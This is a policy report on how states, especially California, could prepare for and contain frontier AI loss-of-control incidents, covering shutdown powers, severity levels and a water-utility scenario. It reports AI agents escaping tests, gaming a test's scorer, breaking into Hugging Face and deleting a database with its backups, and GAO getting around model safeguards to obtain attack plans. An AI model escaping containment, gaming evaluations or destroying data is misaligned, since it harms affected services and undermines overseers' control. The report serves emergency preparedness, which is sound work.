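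In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies. They cited data security, and the national cybersecurity response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete important emails or data. The restriction fits Apollo's advice to limit where organisations use AI systems.

China's leaders have also begun to speak more directly about loss of control. At a conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent it and for early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists the speech among statements that suggest China would cooperate on AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in September, TC260 issued a third version of its AI safety framework and China's AI regulator warned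 about loss of control.

Day-to-day regulation may have changed less. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities were still mainly concerned with information security and political content. It considered proposals based on loss of control unlikely to gain support. China has a national structure that could handle an AI emergency, but there is less evidence that it has worked out how to stop an escaped model.

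### Who decides, and what happens if containment fails?

| Proposal | Who declares an incident | On what evidence | Who contains it | If containment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Federal officials, alerted by a new AI office | Interviews, tests, company reports, whistleblowers | Federal government | Few options once others have the weights |
| Somani and colleagues | No single official; developers escalate | Shared criteria, tests and monitoring | Mainly developers | More research needed |
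| Stix and colleagues | Left open | Damage, with a line at $1.4 billion | Mainly developers and users, by limiting access beforehand | Emergency plans that others would write |
| Gruetzemacher | Automatic systems for accidents; senior officials for adversaries | Preset limits for accidents; verification for adversaries, with no method given | Operators of data centres, networks and power systems | More severe measures, until control is impossible to regain |
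| Zhang and colleagues | Developers and the authorities | Capability tests, users' requests, signs of self-copying | Developers and cloud providers | Outside experts may help |

The researchers broadly agree that the developer will often see the problem first, but they differ over whether it should also be in charge. Somani et al. and Zhang et al. give developers most of the immediate work, which makes sense while the model is running on the company's own servers. Wasil et al. want the federal government to step in within two days because they expect competition to discourage the company from stopping. Both approaches could be right at different times, with the developer acting in the first hour and a public official able to overrule it if it delays.

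The evidence is a bigger problem. Economic damage is easy to understand but appears late. Test results are available sooner but may be a poor guide to what a model will do in practice. Neither would have added much at OpenAI, where the responders already had direct evidence of the problem and needed a rule requiring them to act on it.

### What is left for a state agency

Gruetzemacher describes circuit breakers for a single facility, a country and the world, but none for states. Wasil and colleagues write for the federal government, and Zhang and colleagues for the Chinese authorities. It is understandable that these plans don't focus on states, since a state can't negotiate with China or switch off a data centre in another country. These researchers do not address whether a state could legally order a data centre within its own borders to disconnect.

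States can still use some of the advice. An emergency agency could write a short guidebook for officers who know nothing about AI, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. It could also apply Apollo's questions to the AI systems that state agencies use.

Gruetzemacher's most useful idea for emergency managers is to plan for the damage that containment would do. If the federal government shut down several data centres to stop an agent, hospitals might lose access to their records and shops might not get deliveries. He recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power, in plans that may look much like ordinary disaster plans. Cal OES already does similar work for earthquakes, but it would need advance notice of a shutdown because the shutdown could cause the first emergency that residents noticed.

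### Speculative, untested and expensive

None of Apollo's 12 scenarios has happened, and those of Wasil and colleagues rest on contested assumptions, one of which is that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research. Sceptics can therefore fairly say that these plans are based on fiction. Wasil and colleagues answer that governments prepare for plausible threats without waiting for certainty.

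AI agents have since escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, which strengthens the researchers' case but doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread. That is a good reason to prepare for frequent, moderate incidents. Contact lists, drills and manual backups would also help in an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth having even if the extreme scenarios are wrong.

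A second problem is that hardly anyone has tested the containment measures. Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people in 2024, but that product ran on its own servers. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July 2026 was incomplete at first. Gruetzemacher points to the success of circuit breakers in other fields. A stock exchange, for example, can stop trading when an index falls by a set percentage, but nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold for AI. He acknowledges that some other ideas, such as releasing one AI system to hunt down another, are entirely hypothetical.

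Exercises can fill part of this gap. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played government agencies and others facing ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. They had to share information and choose a response before they knew what had happened. Such an exercise can show whether officials would call the right people in time, but not whether a shutdown would stop the model, which requires a technical test.

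The hardest objection to answer is that a major shutdown could kill people who depend on the services it interrupts, possibly in response to a false alarm. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials keep the response proportionate by using a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage those measures would cause.

Officials could wait too long under this rule if they count only the damage so far. Suppose shutting down a group of data centres would cost $2 billion, and an agent running there has caused $100 million in losses. Counting only those losses, officials would wait. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent will cause another $50 billion in damage, the expected loss is $5 billion, and a shutdown that would reliably stop the agent is worth the cost. Officials would have to guess that probability, probably within hours and with the developer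 as their main source.

Officials can do more to reduce the harm from shutting down data centres than to reduce the uncertainty about whether an alarm is real. If hospitals and utilities can manage for three days without the data centres, a false alarm does much less harm, and officials can justify acting on weaker evidence.

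## Could a state order an AI system shut down?

California's Governor could probably order a company in the state to switch off an AI model during a declared emergency. No California law specifically provides for this, and the fine for refusing would be trivial for a frontier developer. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended a dedicated shutdown power, but the Legislature has not yet created one. An order under either power would work only on copies of the model that someone the state can compel is able to switch off.

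### What the Governor can already do

The California Emergency Services Act lets the Governor proclaim a state of emergency when people and property face disaster or "extreme peril". The problem must also be too big, or likely to become too big, for any single city or county to handle. The definition, in section 8558 of the Government Code, lists causes including epidemics, earthquakes, plant disease, cyberterrorism and "other conditions", but doesn't mention AI.

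"Cyberterrorism" would describe a person using a model to attack the power grid. It wouldn't naturally describe the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to fool a test's scorer, but "other conditions" probably covers such cases. In 2008 a state appeal court accepted prison overcrowding, which also isn't on the list, as grounds for a proclamation by Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger.

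The size requirement is a bigger obstacle. One company stopped the agents on its own servers in July 2026, so it would be hard to argue that the attack was beyond local control. The requirement would be much easier to meet if an agent were moving through water utilities in several counties. The Governor wouldn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt, because peril is enough.

Once the Governor proclaims a state of emergency, section 8627 lets him use all of the state's police power, its general authority to make rules for health and safety, in the affected area. Newsom relied on this section in March 2020 when he ordered Californians to stay at home and many businesses had to close. In *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), an appeal court confirmed that a governor's emergency orders can make new rules for the public as well as direct state agencies. Ordering one company to suspend one model seems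 modest compared with the stay-at-home order.

Under section 8572, the Governor may also "commandeer" private property and personnel if the state pays their reasonable value. The wording covers servers and data centres, but taking over a data centre would rarely help. State officials wouldn't know which of its thousands of machines were running the agent, and the developer's engineers could probably stop it sooner remotely.

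Anyone who disobeys an emergency order commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in jail. The prospect of jail might persuade an executive to comply, and the state could ask a court to enforce the order, but going to court takes time. A larger gap is that the state has these powers only once an emergency begins. It can't use them to require a company to build and test a way to shut down its model beforehand, and that work can't be done in an afternoon.

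In his executive order of September 2026, Newsom asked for advice on new laws and did not invoke the emergency powers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't itself require a shutoff. Newsom's not invoking the existing powers is only weak evidence that his lawyers doubted them, since he wasn't trying to stop an attack in progress.

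### From SB 1047 to the November report

SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model, according to the bill summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The shutdown would have had to cover the training itself and any copies of the model the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who used them for such models. The bill would not have let any official order an immediate shutdown, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order.

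TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047, and that opponents complained of "technically infeasible requirements". That complaint is strongest for copies a developer no longer controls, which the final bill excluded from its shutdown requirement. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing the bill didn't mention a kill switch, the popular name for a shutdown mechanism, in their 2025 report.

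The break-ins of 2026 revived the idea. In his September order, the Governor of California asked the Government Operations Agency whether the state should require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation continually checking that it worked. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes the Governor's change of position to growing public alarm about catastrophic harm from AI.

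The agency answered in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. The agency recommends that developers of large AI systems write containment protocols, have independent organisations verify them, and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

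Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the agency envisions several levels of intervention rather than a single on-off switch. The agency would also cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. The shutdown power depends heavily on faster reporting, because officials need to know about an incident before they can order a company to stop.

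The proposed power probably wouldn't have made much difference at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, but the state didn't know about it and so hadn't asked them to stop. In July the company voluntarily shut down the research model but at first missed one version. An order would have required OpenAI to do what it was already trying to do, whereas with a containment protocol that someone had already checked, the company might have found that version.

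Arranging checks of the protocols will also take time. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The agency therefore suggests that California license the auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

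Some of the other recommendations are meant to prevent emergencies. The state would set baseline safety and security standards for all AI developers, drawing on national and international ones. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. To make a cap possible, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Setting the cap would require a regulator with technical staff and months to study the question, so it would not suit an emergency agency's duty officer.

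Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. In September, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent would commit to Newsom's plans. After the November report, Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators cannot propose new bills until 7 December, so there is no bill yet to compare with the recommendations. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

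### Federal proposals and a federal precedent

In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the details:

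- The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million in the previous year.
- Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days.
- A company without a working shutdown capability could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

The penalties are large enough to matter, unlike California's $1,000 fine. But the bill shares two weaknesses with SB 53. Its 15-day deadline is far too long for an emergency power, and it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

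Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January, but in late November it was still in committee. If it fails, someone will have to introduce it again. Lieu will then be in a better position, as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

The federal government has already caused a shutdown without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the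 controls on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

A limited order became a total one because the company had no way to carry out the limited version. A state could have the same problem if it told a developer to block only "dangerous" uses of a model and the developer could not reliably recognise them.

### What would officials switch off?

"Shut it down" can mean several very different things:

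| Target | How to stop it | Who can do it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | End its program and cancel its passwords | The customer or developer | It may have started other agents or left access for them elsewhere |
| One deployment, such as a hospital's | Block the customer's account | The developer | The hospital loses every use of the model, and other customers may have the same fault |
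| A whole model | Withdraw it from all customers and stop internal use | The developer, if it runs every copy | Every service that depends on the model stops |
| A data centre | Disconnect its network or power | The operator | Unrelated customers lose service, and the agent may be running somewhere else too |

Officials would normally want to start at the top of the table and move down only if that failed. This may be too slow when hundreds of agents are cooperating, as they did at Hugging Face. Stopping the whole test would have been the better first step there.

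If an agent runs essential equipment, such as a water plant's pumps, someone has to take over the controls before the agent stops. A shutdown also shouldn't destroy evidence. The developer can stop running a model while keeping its weights and logs. Investigators will need them, and the company can use them to restore service after a false alarm.

### When hospitals and utilities depend on the model

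The June suspension lasted more than two weeks. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new, few essential services depended on them yet. A similar suspension of an older, widely used model could do much more harm.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. For the first few hours of a shutdown, pharmacists could check the riskiest prescriptions by hand. By the second week, the hospital might have to postpone operations or bring in more staff. If forty hospitals in the region used the same model, they would all compete for the same pharmacists. Cal OES can arrange mutual aid when one hospital is short-staffed, but this works poorly when every neighbouring hospital is short-staffed too.

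If the hospital gets the model through a software supplier, it would want to know in advance how quickly that supplier could switch to another developer's model. Some could switch within minutes, while others would have to test the replacement first.

The harm a shutdown could do to customers such as hospitals is a reason to exempt them, but only if the developer can separate their use from the dangerous use. If the fault is in one customer's agent, the developer can usually leave hospitals connected. But if the model itself has been deceiving its users, a hospital is one of the least suitable places to keep using it.

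### Copies that an order cannot reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's copies. California could order a particular person or company in the state to stop running its copy. That might help if the problem were one careless business, but it would do nothing about thousands of anonymous users.

Stolen weights pose the same difficulty, and the thief is also hiding. The best remaining option may be to turn to the company that owns the computers. A frontier model usually needs expensive hardware, so a thief may have to rent it, and a cloud provider that recognised the model could close the account. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have been useful here, though not against a foreign government running the model on its own machines.

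A state may be able to order a shutdown even when the AI system runs on computers in another state. California has authority over companies based there, and according to Newsom's September order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. If an engineer in San Francisco can stop a model remotely, officials don't have to send anyone to the Texas data centre where it runs. It is less clear that the existing emergency powers extend this far, because section 8627 limits them to the area the Governor has designated, and the company could argue that the order really regulates computers in Texas. A dedicated law could clarify what the state intended, but the company could still raise constitutional objections.

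If a developer has no office, staff or servers in California, the state would need help from the federal government or another state to shut down the developer's AI system. Meanwhile, California could tell utilities to disconnect from the internet or block known addresses.

### Could officials get it wrong?

Much of the opposition to a shutdown power concerns what would trigger it. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI, 2026), a blog post for risk managers, argues that the state and federal proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. This is worrying because the federal bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly. According to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the term means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Like the definition in the EU's Code of Practice, this could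 include a coding assistant's ordinary mistake, so CISA would have to write narrower rules.

It would help to base shutdown orders on observable conditions. For example, a law could allow an order when a model is acting inside an essential service's systems without permission and the developer can't show within an hour that it has stopped the model. These conditions would miss some dangers, such as a model helping someone make a toxin, so the law would need a separate trigger for those.

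Even with good triggers, officials will sometimes act on false information, and a future governor might use the power against a company for political reasons. A short time limit would reduce the damage. For instance, an order could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the Governor could be required to give the Legislature written reasons. Anthropic, which lost the use of two models in June, still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

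The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally entitles a business to a hearing before the government shuts it down, but there is an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a mine immediately if it threatened public safety. The law gave inspectors reasonably specific criteria and let the owner get a prompt review afterwards. An AI shutdown law with both features would be fairly likely to survive a due process challenge. A law that let an official stop any "dangerous" model, without such criteria or review, would be easier to challenge.

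### Interstate commerce and pre-emption

A company could also argue that California may not interfere with commerce in the other 49 states. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise most of those pigs in other states. But switching off a model for users everywhere burdens commerce more than setting conditions for sales in California, and a court could still find that burden excessive compared with the benefit to Californians.

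An order that only required the developer to stop serving California would be the easiest to defend in court, but it might be useless. If a customer in Ohio is running the agent that is attacking a water plant in Fresno, the developer has to stop it in Ohio. The state would therefore do better to target the particular agent or account, wherever it is.

Congress could remove the state's power, since a valid federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. It hadn't done so for frontier AI by late November 2026. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but Lieu's office replied that only Congress can establish a national framework that pre-empts state laws.

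The main bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A power to order an emergency shutdown doesn't clearly fall under any of these. But independent checks of the shutdown mechanism would probably count as audits, and requirements to report faster would fall under incident reporting. California might then be able to order a shutdown but not to learn of the emergency in time or check that the mechanism worked.

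On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but the revised bill text was still not out a week later. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Congress therefore seems less likely to block a California shutdown law than it did in the summer, though the final wording could easily change that.

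### Switching off the defenders

Defenders use AI too, including in California's AI Cyber Defense Program. If attackers and defenders use the same model, shutting it down everywhere would stop both from using it. Attackers might try to cause a false alarm so that the state shuts down a model its own defenders use.

Withdrawing a whole model could also cut off the state's defenders, which is a serious objection to doing so. It is only a weak objection to stopping an agent or blocking an account. A developer could keep the defenders connected while cutting off everyone else if it had listed those customers separately beforehand. Keeping them connected would be unwise if investigators suspected the model of deliberately helping the attackers, so the state's security teams should also be able to work with another developer's model, and practise doing so.

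### Has anyone tested a shutdown?

The best public evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a whole model comes from June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive on a Friday and disabled access to both models late the same day. A cooperative company can therefore cut off its customers within hours, which counters the claim that quick withdrawal is technically infeasible.

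The case was easy in other respects, because the models weren't resisting and no agent had escaped to outside computers. Blocking customers also doesn't stop a model running inside the company, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. Stopping an internal model is harder, and OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July is better evidence of how that can go wrong. A few developers describe drills and rollbacks, but outsiders can check little of what they describe.

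For a realistic test, an independent organisation could place harmless marked agents in several parts of a company's infrastructure, including one on a rented outside server. It would then ask the company's engineers to stop them all, without telling them which systems they had to find, and record how long they took, which agents they missed and which legitimate services they interrupted. Developers could volunteer for this without a new law, and Cal OES could ask to watch.

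## How would a state write the playbook?

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have published or commissioned a playbook for frontier AI incidents. Some may have one privately, since states keep many emergency plans confidential. A state could write one using the six planning steps in Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote for any kind of hazard. Much of the playbook would look like an ordinary disaster plan. The new material would mainly be a set of triggers and a way to find whoever can stop the AI system.

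### What states have so far

In September 2026, California had a good opportunity to order a playbook. The Governor's executive order that month had the Government Operations Agency consult Cal OES, but only about amending the state's AI safety laws. The Governor's November summary of the resulting advice lists new powers over developers but doesn't mention a plan for how officials would use them in an emergency.

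Several documents have similar names but other purposes. The Urban Institute, a think tank, has written an AI playbook for state and local leaders, but it is about adopting AI agents responsibly (Levinson, 2026, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*). Virginia's template covers state agencies' own use of AI, and the playbook that California's AB 979 requires may be mostly about sharing information. Private organisations don't seem to be far ahead. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many have tested plans for ransomware and data theft, but few have updated them for AI.

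The most useful starting point is the federal *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents (it calls them "super intelligence" agents). It defines two kinds of event, neither of which requires an injury. In a control incident, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

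A state could adopt both definitions so that its duty officers and the developers' engineers use the same words. It would also need to include cases where an attacker tricked an agent into acting, which NIST, NSA and CISA don't count as uninstructed actions. The distinction helps a developer work out what to fix, but it doesn't change the help a county needs when it has no water.

### Who has to be in the room?

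FEMA's first step is to form a planning team. Under the cyber planning guide that FEMA wrote with CISA, the plan should also name a backup for every member of the response team. For a frontier AI playbook, the planning team should include at least:

- Cal OES planners and Cal-CSIC, who would run the response
- engineers from each frontier developer who have authority to stop a model
- cloud providers, which can close an account that an agent is using
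- water, power and telephone companies, and hospitals
- county emergency managers
- state and county public health officers
- state police and the FBI
- independent AI researchers who can question a developer's account of events

Developers would probably offer to send their policy staff, who are used to meeting officials but are unlikely to know how long it takes to find every running copy of a model. Developers should supply facts like this, but the state should set the triggers, since a company has an interest in setting them high.

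The Attorney General's office is harder to include because it would handle any penalties and is already suing OpenAI. A company's lawyers may not want engineers to describe weaknesses in front of it. The office could review the draft without attending those sessions. The planners would have less legal advice during the sessions, but they would probably get franker answers.

### What is the state planning for?

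The second step is to understand the situation, which includes deciding what could go wrong. Cal OES already has to do part of this work, because section 11549.65 of the California Government Code requires it to analyse generative AI's threats to critical infrastructure. The Governor receives recommendations if they are needed, and the Legislature gets a high-level summary every year. The section doesn't require Cal OES to give anything to utilities or counties, so the people who would have to act on the analysis may never see it. Writing a version for them would be a sensible first task for the planning team.

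Planners also have new evidence about misuse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results in November. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO picked the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to a scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

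GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans described how to build and set off a bomb in a vehicle. The other two described attacks on the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The plans included specific targets, timing and methods, and GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that they were viable. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but GAO got around them with common techniques.

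The platforms provided no new information, but GAO found that they turned scattered material into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That speed makes such attacks somewhat more likely but doesn't change what they would do to the public. California's hospitals and utilities should already have plans for a bombing or a damaged substation. The test can't show which company has the best safeguards, because each platform was tested on only one of the two scenarios.

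The state shouldn't count on SB 53 for a warning of this kind of attack, because the weapons the act lists don't include conventional bombs or firearms. But a developer that suspends an account over an attack plan has information the police would want. The planning team could ask each developer what it does after such a suspension.

Planners can't write a separate plan for every way an AI system might fail. It is more practical to sort the hazards by what happens to the public:

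| Consequence | Who would probably notice first | What helps whatever the cause | What is different with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | The utility and its customers | Generators, water tankers, manual controls | Other operators with the same AI system may fail at the same time |
| Biological event | Doctors and county health departments | Testing, isolation, medical supplies | A developer may have the conversation that shows what someone made |
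| Spreading cyberattack | Security staff at several organisations | Disconnecting systems, new passwords, clean backups | Agents may spread faster than people can warn one another |
| Loss of trusted communications | Residents and officials who get conflicting messages | Radio, printed phone numbers, calling back | Fake voices and videos can imitate the people who would correct them |

One event can cause several of these. According to a 2018 federal advisory report cited by Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a major grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare. A plan for an outage should therefore assume that telephones may fail too.

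The cyberattack row has the most evidence. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity. A small water utility could protect itself quite well against that attack, and perhaps against many careless AI agents, by using strong passwords and requiring that second proof.

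A biological event is the hardest to cover in the same document because it may develop over weeks, public health officers would have to lead, and there may be no AI system to switch off. The playbook should give those officers a named contact at each developer and otherwise refer them to the state's existing epidemic plans.

### Setting goals

FEMA's third step is to set goals and objectives. "Respond quickly to AI incidents" is too vague to test. An illustrative set of objectives, with figures that a planning team would need to argue about, might be:

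- Reach an engineer at every known frontier developer within 30 minutes, at any hour.
- Warn operators of similar systems within two hours of a confirmed break-in at an essential service.
- Get safe water or backup power to affected hospitals within four hours.
- Give the public instructions within one hour of finding a danger to health, even if nobody knows the cause.

None of these requires the state to understand why a model misbehaved. That is deliberate, because the explanation could take months.

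### An illustration: four severity levels

The fourth step is to develop the plan. Its core would be a small set of severity levels, so that the duty officer doesn't have to invent a response during an incident. The levels below are illustrative, and no agency has adopted them.

| Level | Observable trigger | Who gets a call | Who leads | What they decide | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
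| 1. Watch | An agent gets past a security barrier inside its developer's systems | Cal-CSIC's duty officer | Cal-CSIC | Has it stopped? What could it reach outside? | The developer confirms that it has stopped the agent and closed the route |
| 2. Alert | An agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, or someone steals a model's weights; essential services still work | Also Cal OES's senior duty officer, the FBI, every frontier developer and operators of similar systems | Cal-CSIC | Whose agent is it? What should operators do now? | The victim has removed the agent and the developer has stopped it; stolen weights become a police matter once operators have a warning |
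| 3. Regional emergency | An essential service fails or becomes unsafe and there are signs of an AI agent, or there is evidence that someone has used a model to make a weapon | Also affected counties, the service's regulator, public health and the Governor's office | Cal OES and the county together; public health in a biological event | Whether to disconnect systems, what to tell residents, who gets help first | The service has been safe for 24 hours with no new agent activity, or police and public health have contained the weapon |
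| 4. State emergency | Essential services fail in two or more counties, or nobody has stopped the agent six hours after Level 3 began | Also federal agencies and neighbouring states | The director of Cal OES, under the Governor | Whether to proclaim an emergency, order a shutdown or ask for outside help | No new agent activity for 12 hours, and counties can manage with ordinary mutual aid; the incident then drops to Level 3 |

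These levels depend on what people can already see, as a nuclear operator's emergency levels do, whereas the federal cyber scale is based on expected impact. They also depend on whether anyone can stop the cause. A small outage caused by an AI agent that is still out of control may need more senior attention than a larger outage that is over.

The six-hour limit is there because responders tend to believe they are about to solve the problem. OpenAI's agents kept their access for a week after its staff decided to let the June test continue. If the level rises automatically, responders can get help without having to admit failure. Six hours is only a guess, and the state should change it if exercises show it is too long or too short.

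Under these levels, OpenAI's security alert of 27 June would have been a Level 1 incident, and the entry into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later a Level 2 incident. But Level 1 depends almost entirely on the developer choosing to call the state. Current California law usually doesn't require the developer to do so, so the state would need a voluntary agreement or a new law for Level 1 to work.

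The duty officer also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and a sensible one is to pick the higher level and lower it later. Signs of an AI agent could include activity too fast for a person, notes that agents have left for one another, or a report from the developer. Human hackers also use automated tools, so officers will sometimes be wrong. A mistake at Level 2 means some unnecessary phone calls, but one at Level 4 could do much more harm, so the director and the Governor make the decisions there.

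### Working without the affected AI

A playbook stored only on a network may be out of reach when that network fails. Each duty officer should have a printed copy with telephone numbers, and the operations centres should have radios and satellite phones that staff have used recently. These preparations are worth paying for even if no frontier model ever escapes. Experts quoted in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) advise state and local governments to treat outages as a "new normal", because people are finding so many more flaws in software.

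Cal OES would also need to list the AI tools it relies on, including any built into software it bought for another purpose. If an agency uses a model to translate warnings into Vietnamese, for example, it needs the phone number of a human translator. Another developer's model could also serve as a backup, but not if the network is down.

A utility should also keep at least one backup of its settings where no AI agent can reach it, such as on a disconnected drive in a locked cabinet. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, recounts how an AI agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted a live customer database and its backups in nine seconds. The company had put the agent in a test environment that was supposed to be separate from its live systems.

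Responders also have to know that an order is real. GAO lists convincing phishing messages and deepfakes among the ways AI magnifies attacks. Someone could use AI to imitate the voice of the Cal OES director and tell a utility to reconnect its control system. The utility can guard against this by hanging up and calling back on the printed number before it connects or disconnects anything. The call adds a minute or two, which is acceptable in nearly every case.

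### What to tell the public before the facts are clear

Residents mostly need to know what to do, and officials can often tell them before anyone knows the cause. Suppose a utility can't trust its chlorine readings. A first message might read: "Do not drink tap water in these six cities. We cannot yet confirm that it is safe. Boiling it may not help. Bottled water is available at the county fairgrounds. We will update you at 8 a.m."

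The message doesn't mention AI. If officials said at this point that an AI agent might be responsible, they could frighten people whose water is safe, and they might have to retract the statement within hours. But if journalists ask about AI, officials should say they are looking into it. A flat denial that turned out to be false would be very damaging, particularly in an incident where people already doubt what they hear.

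Boiling water kills germs but doesn't remove excess chemicals, so a standard boil-water notice would be wrong if someone might have changed the chemical dosing. The planning team can have the utility and its regulator write notices for both cases in advance, with translations, and agree on who chooses between them.

### Seventy-two hours at a water utility

A hypothetical case shows how the levels would work and where the state would get stuck. A frontier developer is testing whether its agents can attack a simulated water plant. On Thursday, some of the agents reach the internet and start looking for a real plant with the same control software, to learn how it behaves. The developer's security tool raises an alert, but the on-call staff judge it to be minor and nobody tells the state.

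By Friday night, the agents have found a contractor's login for a water utility that serves six cities in one California county. They send so many commands that the control system starts to fail, though they aren't trying to harm anyone.

| Hour | What happens | What officials do | What the state lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, 2 a.m. The control screens freeze and two pumping stations stop. Staff suspect a broken server and drive out to run the pumps by hand. | Nothing yet | **Information:** it doesn't know about Thursday's alert |
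| 2 | Water pressure falls in the hills, and a hospital calls. | The county opens its operations centre and requests tankers | Nothing specific to AI |
| 3 | A hand test finds more chlorine than the screen shows. | The utility and its regulator tell customers not to drink the water | **Information:** nobody knows which readings are right |
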